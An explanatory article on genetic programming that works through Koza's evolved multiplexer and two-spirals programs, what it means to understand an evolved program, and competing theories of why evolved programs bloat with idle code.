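# Evolved programs that worked but were hard to understand: cases from genetic programming and what they teach about machine-made knowledge

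## How genetic programming works, and what it means to understand a program

Genetic programming is a search method that breeds computer programs. It keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a task, and builds new programs from parts of the better ones. It repeats this generation after generation until a program does the task or time runs out. The user specifies what the program has to achieve and which operations it may use, and the search determines its structure. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, gave the method its standard form around 1990, and people have since used it to produce formulas, sorting procedures, electronic circuits and software repairs.

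Quite a few of these programs worked, but the people who bred them could not explain how or why. Whether anyone should rely on such a program depends on what other evidence they have, such as a test on every possible input, a test on fresh data, or an explanation found later. In some cases they have no such evidence.

This was a strange thing to offer programmers. In *Genetic Programming*, a 1994 review of Koza's 1992 book of the same name, Varhol began by describing the kind of program everyone approves of, one that is short, efficient, always correct, and easy to follow, and then told his readers to discard that idea of a program.

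The idea is older than Koza. Alan Turing compared program search to evolution in 1948 and 1950, R. M. Friedberg built an early "learning machine", and Lawrence Fogel evolved finite state machines (simple devices that step between a fixed number of states) in the 1960s. According to McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, in the 1980s Smith bred lists of rules, Cramer bred the first tree-structured programs, and Fujiki and Dickinson bred code in the programming language Lisp. By the same account, Koza mainly added a way of recombining trees, plus a large stock of test problems on which the method succeeded.

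### Breeding a switch

One of those problems, the 11-multiplexer, is small enough to follow from beginning to end. A multiplexer is a selector switch in digital electronics. This one has eleven inputs, each 0 or 1. Three are address bits (A0, A1, A2) and eight are data bits (D0 to D7). The address bits form a binary number, 4×A2 + 2×A1 + A0, and the correct output is the data bit with that number. So if A2 is 1, A1 is 0 and A0 is 1, the address is 5, and the output should be the value of D5.

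Koza reported a run on this task in 1990 and devoted a 1991 paper to it, *A Hierarchical Approach to Learning the Boolean Multiplexer Function*. Before a run, someone must choose the function set, the list of operations that programs may use. Here it contained AND, OR, NOT and IF. IF takes three arguments, and (IF a b c) returns b when a is 1 and c when a is 0.

The programs are S-expressions, nested lists in which the operation comes first and its arguments follow. For example, (+ X (* Y 2)) means X + 2Y. Each S-expression is equivalent to a tree, with an operation at the top, a branch for every argument, and variables or constants as the leaves. Every function, variable or constant counts as one point, and a program's size is its number of points, so the example has size five. The notation comes from Lisp, where a program is also a piece of data. This is convenient for breeding, because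 the system can both cut up a program as a list and run it.

The run starts with 4,000 random programs. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes two simple ways of making them. The "full" method picks functions at random until the tree reaches a set depth, and then picks only leaves. The "grow" method picks from both functions and leaves, so some branches stop early. Neither method gives much variety by itself. If "grow" chose among four functions and eleven leaves with equal probability, it would pick a leaf 11 times out of 15, and most of the trees would be very small. To increase variety, Koza made half the population with each method, over a range of depths.

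Next, the system scores every program by running it. A fitness case is one test input together with its wanted output. Eleven bits allow 2,048 combinations, and Koza used all of them as fitness cases, so a program's score was the number of combinations, out of 2,048, for which it gave the right bit. (The same problem survives as a teaching example. DEAP's *Multiplexer 3-8 Problem*, a page in the documentation of an evolutionary computing library, scores programs on the same 2,048 cases.)

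It helps the search that some bad programs score higher than others. Each of the eight addresses accounts for 256 cases. A program that always returns D0 gets all 256 right at address 0 and, by chance, half of them right at each of the other addresses, for a score of 1,152. The program (IF A0 D1 D2) is right about two addresses and scores 1,280. Returning the wrong data bit at one address lowers the score by 128 points, so scores rise in steps as programs get more addresses right.

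The system then selects parents. In tournament selection, which Poli and colleagues call the most common method, it draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the best score as a parent. Mediocre programs still have some chance of breeding, because a draw may contain nothing better. Another method makes a program's chance of breeding proportional to its score. On the raw multiplexer scores, a program with 1,920 would be only about 7 percent more likely to be chosen than one with 1,792, whereas a tournament that contains both never picks the worse one.

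Crossover turns two parents into a new program. The system picks a random point in each parent, copies the first parent, cuts away the subtree at the chosen point, and puts a copy of the second parent's subtree in its place. Take these two parents, each of which scores 1,280:

```
(IF A0 D1 D2)
(AND (NOT A1) (IF A2 D4 D0))
```

Suppose the random choice falls on D2 in the first and on the IF in the second. The child is then

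```
(IF A0 D1 (IF A2 D4 D0))
```

and it scores 1,408. Another choice of points could just as well have produced something worse than either parent. But the child is always a program that runs, because every function here accepts bits and returns a bit, so any subtree fits anywhere.

Another operation, mutation, replaces a random part of one program with new random code. McDermott and O'Reilly explain that Koza kept mutation to a minimum to make clear that genetic programming differs from random search.

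The whole procedure is to score programs, select among them, cross them, and repeat. The score depends only on a program's outputs, so in this plain form of genetic programming, a program gains nothing by being short, handling similar situations in similar ways, or using ideas a person would recognise. McDermott and O'Reilly contrast this with inductive programming, a neighbouring field whose methods typically handle only programs already known to be correct. Genetic programming handles well-formed programs, most of which are wrong, and relies on testing to find the correct ones.

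### The perfect child

In generation 9 of Koza's run, a parent that scored 1,792 and a parent that scored 1,920 had a child that scored 2,048. Counting the random start as generation 0, the search had by then gone through at most 40,000 programs, or about 82 million single tests. (There are 2 to the power 2,048 different Boolean functions of eleven inputs, a number with 617 digits. Blind guessing was never an option.) The child has 37 points. Run together on one line it looks like a tangle, but indentation helps, and so does keeping track of which bits the program has already tested on the way to each spot. Here is the whole program, with a note after a semicolon for every test whose result is already settled:

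```
(IF A0
    (IF A2
        (IF A1 D7
               (IF A0 D5 D0))          ; A0 is 1 here, so: D5
        (IF A0                         ; A0 is 1 here, so: next line
            (IF A1 (IF A2 D7 D3) D1)   ; A2 is 0 here, so: D3
            D0))
    (IF A2
        (IF A1 D6 D4)
        (IF A2 D4                      ; A2 is 0 here, so: next lines
            (IF A1 D2
                   (IF A2 D7 D0)))))   ; A2 is 0 here, so: D0
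```

Two repeated tests of A0 and three of A2 can go, each together with a branch that no input ever reaches. Every such deletion removes three points. What's left has 22:

```
(IF A0
    (IF A2
        (IF A1 D7 D5)      ; addresses 7 and 5
        (IF A1 D3 D1))     ; addresses 3 and 1
    (IF A2
        (IF A1 D6 D4)      ; addresses 6 and 4
        (IF A1 D2 D0)))    ; addresses 2 and 0
```

This is a decision tree that is easy to read. It tests the three address bits in the slightly odd order A0, A2, A1, and each of its eight paths ends at the right data bit. For example, when A0 is 1, A2 is 1 and A1 is 0, the address is 5 and the path ends at D5.

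The tidy version also helps explain how two faulty programs could have a faultless child. One half of the tree handles the odd addresses (A0 is 1) and the other half handles the even ones. One parent may have errors only in its even half, and the other only in its odd half. A single well-placed swap can then combine the two correct halves in one program. A program scores 1,920 if it sends one address to the wrong data bit and 1,792 if it makes two such errors, so neither parent needed to be far off.

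The 15 points that fell away are an example of idle code, meaning parts of a program that do not affect its output. Genetic programming researchers call these parts introns, after the stretches of a gene that a cell removes before it makes a protein. Whether code is idle depends on its surroundings. In the expression (IF A0 D5 D0), D0 is idle only because the program has already established that A0 is 1. If crossover had moved the expression to a place where A0 could be 0, D0 would have mattered.

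Idle code can also be reachable. For any program P, the expression (IF A0 P P) gives the same output as P. Both copies run, on different inputs, but the test and one of the copies are unnecessary. Rewriting Koza's child this way once gives a program of 76 points. Doing it ten times in succession gives one of 39,934 points with the same perfect score.

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. As the example shows, a score that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize it. Crossover can produce a child of a different size from its parents, so in theory, as McDermott and O'Reilly note, a tree could grow forever. In practice, people set a hard limit on size or depth and usually reject offspring that exceed it. Researchers have several competing theories about why programs so often grow towards the limit.

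Koza also recorded the perfect child's ancestry, including what each parent contributed and in which generation. The record for this one program filled about 27 pages, since two parents per program over nine generations allow for up to 1,022 ancestors. It is a complete causal history of how the program came to exist, but it is almost useless for explaining why the program works. The 22-point tree explains that well. People who study evolved programs often have excellent ancestry records and could easily mistake them for an understanding of the result.

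### The same task without IF

The 11-multiplexer came out clean partly because IF was on the menu. A multiplexer chooses between inputs, and IF is a choice. Koza also solved the smaller 6-multiplexer, which has two address bits and four data bits, both with IF in the function set and without it. With IF, the answer can be as short as this, at 10 points:

```
(IF A0 (IF A1 D3 D1) (IF A1 D2 D0))
```

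AND, OR and NOT are enough to express the same function, since (IF a b c) has the same value as (OR (AND a b) (AND (NOT a) c)). Replacing each IF by hand in this way gives

```
(OR (AND A0 (OR (AND A1 D3) (AND (NOT A1) D1)))
    (AND (NOT A0) (OR (AND A1 D2) (AND (NOT A1) D0))))
```

which has 22 points. And this is the *considerate* version. Somebody wrote it by translating a clear program piece by piece, and kept the matching halves next to each other. Evolution has no reason to do that, and the program that came out of the run without IF was a thicket.

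Part of the trouble is length. The worse part is that a choice between two things no longer sits in any one place. A reader has to notice that two ANDs, possibly far apart, have opposite conditions and therefore never fire together. Idle code also gets harder to spot. Consider the fragment that picks between D3 and D1, with something extra at the end:

```
(OR (OR (AND A1 D3) (AND (NOT A1) D1)) (AND D3 D1))
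```

The last AND is redundant because whenever D3 and D1 are both 1, one of the earlier ANDs has already returned 1, whatever A1 is. Looking for unreachable branches, the method that cleaned up the 11-multiplexer, would never find this redundancy, because the last AND runs on every input and often returns 1. A person has to reason about all three parts at once to see it.

So readability depends on the vocabulary as well as on the task. Somebody picks the function set before the run starts, often based on whether it makes a solution possible, and that choice strongly affects whether anyone can follow the solution afterwards. Koza could include IF because he knew what a multiplexer does, but for an unsolved problem, nobody knows which operations would make the solution clear.

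### Four things a person may be able to do

"Understanding a program" covers several abilities, and the multiplexers show that they come apart. Someone with an evolved program in hand may be able to:

1. read each step, in the sense of following what the program does to a given input;
2. confirm that the program is correct;
3. predict its output on new inputs without running it;
4. explain why it works, which here means giving an account, shorter than the program itself, that lets a person predict what it will do on new inputs.

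The evolved program is easy to read. Every operation in it is an AND, an OR or a NOT, and a patient person can work through any of the 64 possible inputs by hand. They may follow every step and still have no idea what the program is for. When people call an evolved program opaque, they rarely mean that they can't read it in this sense.

A program can be confirmed correct without anyone reading it. A computer runs the 6-multiplexer program on all 64 inputs, or the 11-multiplexer program on all 2,048, and compares the outputs with the correct answers. This is a complete check, meaning a test or proof that covers every possible input, and it works as well for the tangled tree as for the clean one. If a program passes, its output is certain to be correct.

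But trying every input soon becomes impractical as the multiplexer grows. With four address bits it has 20 inputs and about a million combinations, which is still easy to test. Five address bits make 37 inputs and about 137 billion combinations. Six make 70 inputs and more than 10 to the power 21 combinations, so a person can test only a sample of them unless somebody finds a proof that the program is correct. Such a proof is easier to find for the clean tree than for the tangled one. A person can verify the 22-point program by following its eight paths and comparing each with its address, without running any of the 2,048 cases. With six address bits, the same proof would cover 64 paths, which is tedious but possible.

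A person can predict a program's output without understanding the program. Once the tangled program has passed a check on every possible input, anyone can predict its output without looking at its code, by reading the address bits as a number and naming the data bit at that position. The prediction will always be right, but it relies on knowing the task and trusting the check. If the program had been tested only on a sample of inputs, the same prediction would assume that it behaves the same way on the untested ones. An enormous table of inputs and outputs would also allow perfect prediction for every input it lists, without containing any idea that connects them.

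An explanation of a program has to connect the rule it follows to its structure. For the clean tree, one sentence is enough: each path spells out an address in binary and ends at the data bit with that number. That sentence is shorter than the program, shows why each part is there, and applies to programs that don't exist yet, since anyone who understands it can write the 20-input version. The tangled program follows the same rule, so a person who knows the rule knows *what* it computes. But they would have to do a fair amount of untangling to find out why this particular arrangement of ANDs and ORs computes it.

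The multiplexer is also an easy example to understand, because its rule was known before the program evolved. Koza used the rule to define the task, so anyone reading the evolved tree knew what to look for and could see it after deleting five repeated tests. Ferreira (2001), in *Gene Expression Programming*, contrasts this "well-known boolean function" with another evolved rule that is too complicated for anybody to know what it really does. Koza's 1992 formula for telling two intertwined spirals apart is also a harder case. The inputs are points on a plane, the fitness cases are a sample of them, and no one had a short rule in mind that the formula might turn out to follow.

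## The formula that separated two spirals

The spirals came from neural network research. In the late 1980s Alexis Wieland, of the MITRE Corporation, posted a puzzle to a mailing list. It has 194 dots on a plane, half on one spiral and half on another, and the spirals coil around each other three times. Given a dot's X and Y coordinates, a program must tell which spiral the dot is on. Anyone who plots the dots can see the answer. But Lang and Witbrock (1988) pointed out in *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart* that the task is so far from linear that a neural network has trouble learning it.

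*Two Spirals*, Fahlman's page in a collection of benchmarks, listed the early results. Lang and Witbrock's network had 138 adjustable weights and needed about 20,000 passes through the data with standard training. A later method, which adds units to the network as it learns, needed 1,700. The benchmark's rules were to train on the 194 dots until the system got all of them right and to record how long that took. They did not require a test on any other dots. Fahlman noted that a method that stored the answer for each dot would solve the task quickly, so a perfect score on this benchmark never meant much by itself.

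### Koza's run

Koza took up the task in a 1992 conference paper. His programs could use X, Y, random constants and seven functions: addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, cosine, % and IFLTE. The symbol % stands for division, except that it returns 1 when the denominator is zero, so that no program crashes. IFLTE means "if less than or equal", and (IFLTE a b c d) returns c when a ≤ b and d otherwise. If a program returned a positive number, the dot was assigned to the first spiral, and otherwise to the second. The 194 dots were the fitness cases, and a program's score was its number of hits, or dots classified correctly. The population held 10,000 programs.

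The first program to lead the population was tiny:

```
(SIN (% Y 0.304))
```

The program scored 128, where guessing would score about 97, and the reason is easy to see. The sine changes sign each time Y grows by 0.304π, or about 0.955, so the program divides the plane into horizontal stripes that alternate between the two answers. The arms of the spirals lie exactly 1 apart along any line out from the centre, and near the vertical axis they run almost horizontally. The stripes match the arms well enough there for the program to get all 14 crossings of that axis right. The match is worse away from the axis, where the arms curve.

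In generation 36, a program scored 194 out of 194. It had 179 nodes and contained (% Y 0.304) six times.

### Taking it apart

At the top level, the formula looks like this:

```
(SIN (IFLTE (IFLTE (+ Y Y) (+ X Y) (- X Y) (+ Y Y))
            (* X X)
            (SIN ...)        ; 85 points
            (SIN ...)))      ; 76 points
```

The inner IFLTE tests whether 2Y ≤ X + Y, which simplifies to Y ≤ X. If so, it returns X − Y, and otherwise 2Y. The outer IFLTE compares that result with X² to pick one of two large subtrees, although nothing about spirals suggests comparing X − Y with X².

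A person can keep simplifying the formula in this way. The expression (% Y Y) is always 1, even when Y is zero, because of the patch. The expression (+ (+ X Y) (+ Y Y)) is X + 3Y. The sum of −0.125 and −0.16, which appears five times, is −0.285. Dividing by 0.304 twice is the same as dividing by 0.0924. Testing whether Y ≤ X + Y is the same as testing whether X is at least zero. Even the outermost SIN can be removed, because its argument is a sine and so lies between −1 and 1, and taking the sine of a number in that range never changes its sign.

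All of this brings the formula from 179 points to 150. Here is one of the pieces that remain, after the tidying:

```
(IFLTE (% (SIN (% Y 0.0924)) (+ X Y))
       (% (SIN Y) Y)
       (SIN (SIN (SIN (% (SIN X) -0.285))))
       (% (+ X (* 3 Y)) 0.304))
```

Every step is school mathematics. But why would anyone compare sin(Y/0.0924)/(X + Y) with sin(Y)/Y? The formula has become shorter without becoming clearer.

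Some parts of the formula do make sense on their own, though. The expression sin(sin(X)/−0.285) changes sign at fairly even steps of X, which gives vertical stripes, and it has the right sign at all 12 places where the arms cross the horizontal axis. Elsewhere the formula uses sin(X + 3Y), which gives slanting stripes 0.99 wide. With the horizontal stripes inherited from the start of the run, there are three sets, and each stripe is about as wide as the gap between arms. A short stretch of spiral is nearly straight, so stripes at the right angle fit it, and the IFLTEs switch from one set to another.

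This partly explains how the formula could score so well. It doesn't explain why the switches happen where they do, or account for the last line of the fragment above, which produces slanting stripes only 0.30 wide on a plane where the arms are 1 apart.

### Between the dots

Koza then tested the formula on more dots from the same two spirals. It classified 372 of 388 correctly (96 percent) with twice as many dots, and 1,818 of 1,940 (94 percent) with ten times as many. These percentages may overstate its accuracy on new dots. If the denser sets included the original 194 dots, all the errors were on new ones, and its accuracy on those was about 92 percent in the first test and 93 percent in the second.

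The fragment above shows how such errors arise. It determines the answer on part of the outermost arm, at the lower right. The term sin(Y/0.0924) goes through a full cycle every 0.58 units of Y, while neighbouring training dots on that arm are more than 1 unit apart. So its result can switch back and forth between two training dots without reducing the number of hits.

At the training dot (4.833, −3.229) on this arm of the first spiral, the test selects the narrow slanting stripes, and the answer is right. Halfway to the next training dot, at (4.469, −3.668), still on the first spiral, it selects the vertical stripes, and the answer is wrong.

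The next training dot, at (4.066, −4.066), is odder because the formula divides by X + Y, which is zero there. In exact arithmetic the patch would return 1, the test would select the narrow stripes, and the formula would give the wrong spiral. Koza counted 194 hits, so apparently a rounding error in the stored coordinates kept the sum from being exactly zero in his computer and led to the right answer. Such a hit adds as much to the score as one that reflects the shape of the spirals.

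The formula is still far better than a stored list of answers, which could not classify new dots. It matched the approximate width and direction of the arms over much of the plane. But it did not capture the spirals themselves, which became clear only when Koza drew more dots, because the formula had scored perfectly on the original ones.

### One line of trigonometry

The journalist Kevin Kelly described this run in *Out of Control*, his 1994 book on machines that behave like living things. He printed the whole formula and called it incomprehensible. He also said that almost any high school algebra student could write an elegant one-line equation for the two spirals, but he didn't give one.

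It does exist, and it follows from the code that Wieland wrote to generate the dots, which Fahlman reproduces. For i from 0 to 96, the first spiral has

```
angle = iπ/16
r     = 6.5 − i/16
x     = r sin(angle)
y     = r cos(angle)
```

and the second spiral has the opposite dot, (−x, −y). Each step adds π/16 to the angle and takes 1/16 off the radius. So the angle plus π times the radius never changes: it is 6.5π for every dot on the first spiral, and the sine of 6.5π is 1. A dot on the second spiral has the same radius as its opposite number but an angle larger by π, which makes the total 7.5π and the sine −1.

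To use this, a program has to get the angle and radius back from the coordinates. The radius is √(x² + y²). The angle is atan2(x, y), a version of the arctangent that takes account of which quarter of the plane a dot is in. (It may be off by some number of full turns, but these don't affect a sine.) So the answer is the sign of

```
sin(atan2(x, y) + πr)
```

For example, the dot (6, 0) on the first spiral gives sin(π/2 + 6π) = 1, and the dot (5, 0) on the second gives sin(π/2 + 5π) = −1. The derivation covers every dot on both spirals, however closely they are spaced, and would still hold if the arms extended further outwards.

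Kelly was right about the length but somewhat overestimated the student. Finding the line takes trigonometry and polar coordinates, and it is much easier for someone who has seen how Wieland drew the dots.

Kelly was less right about why the run missed it, which he put down to the lack of any pressure towards simple solutions. Koza's function set had neither an arctangent nor a square root, so no amount of pressure could have produced that line. The arctangent isn't needed, because x cos(πr) + y sin(πr) always has the same sign as the expression above. The missing square root matters more, but a rough approximation is enough, because every dot stays on the correct side as long as the error in the radius is less than 0.5.

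A person who knows this can write a solution with the functions that Koza allowed. In the following version, S is the squared radius, G is a first guess at the radius, and P approximates πr:

```
S = (+ (* X X) (* Y Y))
G = (+ (% X X) (* 0.143 S))
P = (% (+ G (% S G)) 0.637)

(+ (* X (COS P)) (* Y (SIN P)))
```

The implied radius stays within 0.14 of the true one from the innermost dot to the outermost. Written out without abbreviations, the program has 81 points, fewer than half as many as the evolved one, and it correctly classifies any dot added between the originals. So the search space contained a program that a person can explain. Nothing in particular steered the run toward it, because an unfinished calculation of the radius does not separate the spirals at all and so earns no extra hits.

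A misprint in the web edition of Kelly's book also shows how hard the evolved formula is to read. The constant −0.10399997 occurs twice in the formula, and the web edition prints the first one without its minus sign. As printed, the formula gives the wrong spiral for the dots (6, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 0). Restoring the minus sign corrects all three. A reader could notice the error only by working through cases like these, because a positive constant looks as plausible there as a negative one. In the one-line version, a wrong sign in front of πr would make the spirals wind the wrong way, and anyone who understood the line could spot that.

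According to Kelly, Koza eventually worked back through the program's ancestors and traced how it tackled the problem. Kelly describes the program's method only as laborious and roundabout.

### A truck and some pictures

Koza's 1992 paper paired the spirals with a control problem, in which a program had to back a truck and trailer up to a loading dock. The program used the truck's current position and angles to compute how to turn the wheels. The evolved controller had 108 points. This problem has no equivalent of Wieland's code, from which someone could extract a short rule to compare with the evolved program. Simulated trips can also test only a sample of the infinitely many starting positions. Someone who wanted to rely on the controller could run it from many new positions, as Koza did with new dots, but would learn only how often it succeeds, not why it steers as it does.

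Programs that nobody understood caused much less worry in computer graphics. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, bred S-expressions that compute a colour for each position on a screen, using arithmetic, noise generators, blurs and distortions. A person, rather than a scoring rule, looked at a grid of pictures and picked one or two to reproduce. After 10 to 40 generations or more, the pictures could be quite intricate, and the expressions behind them, several of which Sims printed, ran to five or six lines. He reported that users usually stopped trying to understand why an expression produced its picture, and he thought it fortunate that the method didn't require them to.

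Sims had reason to be relaxed about it, because a user who likes a picture has seen all of it, so the expression can't turn out to be wrong in some untested region. The expression still had some practical use. Without understanding it as a whole, a user could change a number in it by hand and watch the picture change, or breed it again later. Sims called one picture in the paper "extinct" because he had made it before the program could save expressions.

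Sims's expressions also show that keeping programs small doesn't make them clear. He set the mutation rates so that a change was slightly more likely to simplify an expression than to complicate it, and the system threw out slow expressions before anyone saw them. People still gave up on understanding the results. One of his simplest examples, (and X Y), has three points. It combines the binary forms of the two coordinates bit by bit and draws a grid with a fractal look, which few people would guess from reading the expression.

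### Koza's defence

Koza did not think this messiness needed an apology. In his 1992 book, he listed parsimony and justifiability among the qualities that people expect of a good solution but that genetic programming does without. By justifiability he meant that a result should follow from its premises by sound reasoning. He told Kelly that parsimony was a "human esthetic" and that people greatly overrate it.

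One of Koza's arguments came from biology. David Stork, then at Stanford, had analysed the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip backwards to escape. The circuit looks needlessly complicated, and an engineer could remove a couple of its loops, but it works and crayfish have kept it. Koza's other argument was practical. When he applied parsimony pressure, a penalty on size, from the start of a run, he got simple programs that performed poorly. He had some evidence that it was better to find a solution first and shorten it afterwards. If preferring short programs makes the search worse, and the computer has no trouble running long ones, it is reasonable to question the preference.

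A short formula that fits the dots is better evidence of a pattern that holds between them than a long one is. Each of the evolved formula's 179 points is a choice among seven functions, two variables and a supply of constants, so writing the formula down takes several hundred bits. Listing the right answers for all 194 dots takes only 194 bits. A formula that long can fit the dots partly by accident, and the flickering test at the lower right shows that this one did. The expression sin(atan2(x, y) + πr) has 15 points when written as a tree, and very few expressions of that size could get 194 dots right by luck. Even someone who didn't know where it came from would have good reason to expect it to hold between the dots.

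The crayfish example doesn't really help Koza here either. The crayfish's circuit has been tested in an enormous number of real escapes, over many generations and in all sorts of conditions, while the spiral formula had been tested on 194 dots. A messy solution can deserve a lot of trust after extensive testing, but the testing is what justifies the trust, so it doesn't extend to messy solutions in general.

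Shortness alone isn't enough, as the 4-point program with 128 hits shows. Koza's position is hard to fault for the multiplexer, where a complete check was possible. But the spirals have infinitely many places between the dots, so trusting a program there takes either tests on more dots or a reason to think it works. Koza tested denser sets of dots and found 16 errors, then 122. The derivation from Wieland's code gives such a reason, so no more dots need checking.

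## Why evolved programs grow and fill with idle code

Koza's multiplexer program had 15 idle points out of 37 after only nine generations of breeding, and longer runs produce much more idle code. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that average program size often stayed level for some generations and then climbed rapidly, usually without a matching improvement in scores. Poli and colleagues point out that some growth is necessary, because a run starts with small random programs that may be too simple to handle every fitness case. But programs kept growing long after this need had passed.

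Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew faster when selection was stronger, and did not bloat when the system ignored their scores. Crossover alone, then, doesn't make programs bloat. Selecting for good scores somehow favours long programs, even though length is not part of the score. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews Tackett's work and later theories.

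### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is that idle code protects a program's children from damage by crossover. Suppose two programs contain the same 20 working points, but one has 20 idle points and the other has 180. Crossover picks its point at random, so it lands in working code half the time in the short program and a tenth of the time in the long one. Changing working code usually does harm, so although the long program is no better at the task, more of its children are as good as it is. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, several studies support the premises that crossover lowers scores more often than it raises them and that a large share of crossovers leave the score unchanged.

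Terence Soule and James Foster proposed a different mechanism in 1998, which they called removal bias. Idle code tends to sit low in the tree, where subtrees are small, so crossover is more likely to be harmless when it removes a small subtree than a large one. The inserted subtree can come from anywhere in the other parent, so its size is not restricted in the same way. On average, children that keep their parent's score therefore gain a larger subtree than they lose.

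William Langdon and Riccardo Poli attributed this growth to the number of long programs. With four two-input functions and six variables, there are 144 possible programs of 3 points, 6,912 of 5 points and 414,720 of 7 points. Above a certain size, the fraction of programs that compute any given function hardly changes with length. There is good evidence for this, including mathematical proofs for programs of this kind. Nearly all the programs that match the current best score are therefore long. Once a run stops finding improvements, it mostly finds other programs with the same score, and these tend to be long.

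The newest of the four, the crossover bias theory of Stephen Dignum and Poli, starts from the fact that crossover doesn't change the average size of programs but spreads the sizes out. When crossover combines two 3-point programs such as (AND D0 D1), choosing every point with equal probability, the child has 3 points in five cases out of nine, 5 points in two cases, and 1 point, a single variable, in the other two. The average is still 3. Repeated crossover produces a great many tiny programs, which can't do any interesting task, so selection discards them and the average rises. Dignum and Poli checked their predicted distribution of sizes in runs without selection. They also showed that bloat was more severe if crossover had time to spread the sizes out before selection began.

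All four mechanisms could operate in the same run, which makes them hard to test separately. Banzhaf and Bakurov, for example, compared runs that used mostly crossover with runs that used mostly mutation. They expected more bloat with crossover but found more with mutation. They concluded that mutation was more destructive and that the programs had grown as protection against it. That may be right, but mutation also inserts new random code. The new pieces may have been larger than the ones they replaced, and average program sizes alone can't rule this out.

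### A hundred thousand generations

Langdon (2017) ran a better test in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*. He took the idea from Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which were still gaining beneficial mutations after more than 60,000 generations. Langdon bred programs for the 6-multiplexer with AND, OR, NAND and NOR (the last two are AND and OR with the answer reversed). He used 500 programs, tournaments of seven and no mutation, and stopped a run when a program grew to a million points.

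In one run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312. They kept growing, and the run hit the size limit after 5,355 generations. A typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 points, of which 111 affected the output.

Selection still had a small effect in this population because crossover occasionally damaged a child. After generation 312, about a third of the generations contained no damaged programs, and most of the others contained only one or two. Langdon examined 6,695 damaged children whose parents were both perfect. In 90 percent of cases, the parent that supplied the root, and usually most of the code, was smaller than average. As the protection theory predicts, small programs were losing more of their children, which pushed the average size up.

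The sizes of the same children were weak evidence for removal bias. Just over half were smaller than the parent that supplied the root, while 30 percent were larger, so harmful crossovers tended to remove more than they added. But the difference was tiny compared with the difference in size between the parents.

The abundance of long programs was not enough to make programs grow. When all the programs had the same score, their average size sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and when Langdon switched selection off, the average seemed to change at random. The size distribution predicted by crossover bias roughly matched the most common sizes and the extremes, but after generation 35, Langdon always found groups of programs that were more alike in size than the theory allows. Crossover bias may matter more early in a run, when many small programs fail. By generation 4,000, hardly any programs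 of any size failed, and perfect programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 points.

Langdon also had to revise the usual picture of how the protection works. Take this expression, in which P does the useful work and Q is some large subtree:

```
(OR P (AND (AND D0 (NOR D0 D0)) Q))
```

NOR returns 1 only when both its inputs are 0, so (NOR D0 D0) is the opposite of D0, and (AND D0 (NOR D0 D0)) is always 0. The outer AND, which combines this result with Q, is therefore also always 0. Crossover can replace Q with any code without changing the output. Langdon uses the word "intron" only for code that can be replaced this safely.

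The piece that always returns 0 is idle too, but it isn't completely safe. If crossover replaces its first D0 with D1, the piece sometimes returns 1, and Q begins to matter. If crossover replaces either of the other two D0s with D1, the piece still always returns 0. Langdon calls such a piece a constant, and he found that most of the protection came from constants. They arise easily in big trees because every function tends to lose information. Two different variables are each 1 on half the inputs, but their AND is 1 on only a quarter, and after enough layers the output may be the same on every input.

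In the 500 generations after the whole population became perfect, 99.6 percent of crossovers changed only code beneath a constant. About 1 in 260 of those crossovers did any damage, compared with about 2 in 5 of the rest.

This suggests that bloat has a limit. If a program has a working core of a certain size, the chance that crossover hits the core is roughly the core's share of the program. Multiplying by the number of children gives the expected number of hits per generation, which drops below one when

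```
program size > population size × core size
```

Beyond that point, there are too few damaged children to drive growth, and program size drifts up and down until some programs are small enough to be vulnerable to damage again. With 500 programs and an average core of 497 points, the limit would be around 250,000 points. Langdon tried to reach it by removing the cap on size and cutting the population to 50, which should lower the limit to about 25,000.

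Ten such runs lasted up to 100,000 generations. Their largest programs had between 3.6 million and 115 million points, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to at most 6 percent of that run's maximum. The typical average over all the runs was 42,507 points. The prediction was right to within a factor of two, which is decent for such a rough argument, though individual runs far exceeded it. Only two of the ten runs solved the problem, so the other eight are evidence about growth in general rather than about the padding around a correct solution.

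Once a program solves the multiplexer perfectly, its score cannot improve. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) moved to a task where small improvements are nearly always possible. Programs had to approximate x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 values of x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and constants. In ten runs with 4,000 programs, the scores kept improving for thousands of generations, and the largest programs reached between 13 and 15 million points. Nine of the best programs still had an average error of more than 0.00002.

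The polynomial equals (x³ − x)², so this program is exactly right:

```
(* (- (* X (* X X)) X)
   (- (* X (* X X)) X))
```

It has 15 points. A run that creeps toward the answer by adding small corrections has no particular reason to come across it.

Some runs with populations of 48 lasted a million generations and produced programs of almost 400 million points. In ten of the eleven runs, programs repeatedly grew past 64 million points and then shrank. In the other run, more than 90 percent of the population ended up with five points each.

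### The arithmetic of average size

Any cause of bloat has to work through selection. The effect of selection on average program size is easy to calculate if a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness and there are no size limits. Ordinary subtree crossover removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so the expected average size of the children equals the expected size of a selected parent.

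Write L for the average size and F for the average fitness of N programs. A program with fitness f has probability f/(NF) of being the one selected. The expected size of a parent is therefore the average of size times fitness, divided by F. The covariance of size and fitness, Cov(size, fitness), is the average of size times fitness minus LF. So

```
expected new average size = (Cov(size, fitness) + L × F) / F
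                          = L + Cov(size, fitness) / F
```

Average size should rise if larger programs tend to be fitter, and fall if they tend to be less fit. In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) connect this kind of equation to Price's theorem, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. Each theory of growth still has to explain why the covariance between size and fitness is positive, and the equation can't be used to choose between them. The equation also explains why program size wandered in Langdon's runs. When every program has the same score, the covariance is zero, so growth is no more likely than shrinkage.

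Parsimony pressure changes the covariance by subtracting a penalty from each program's fitness, usually a constant c times its size. The covariance of size with the new fitness is Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size), where Var(size) is the variance of the sizes. It is zero when

```
c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)
```

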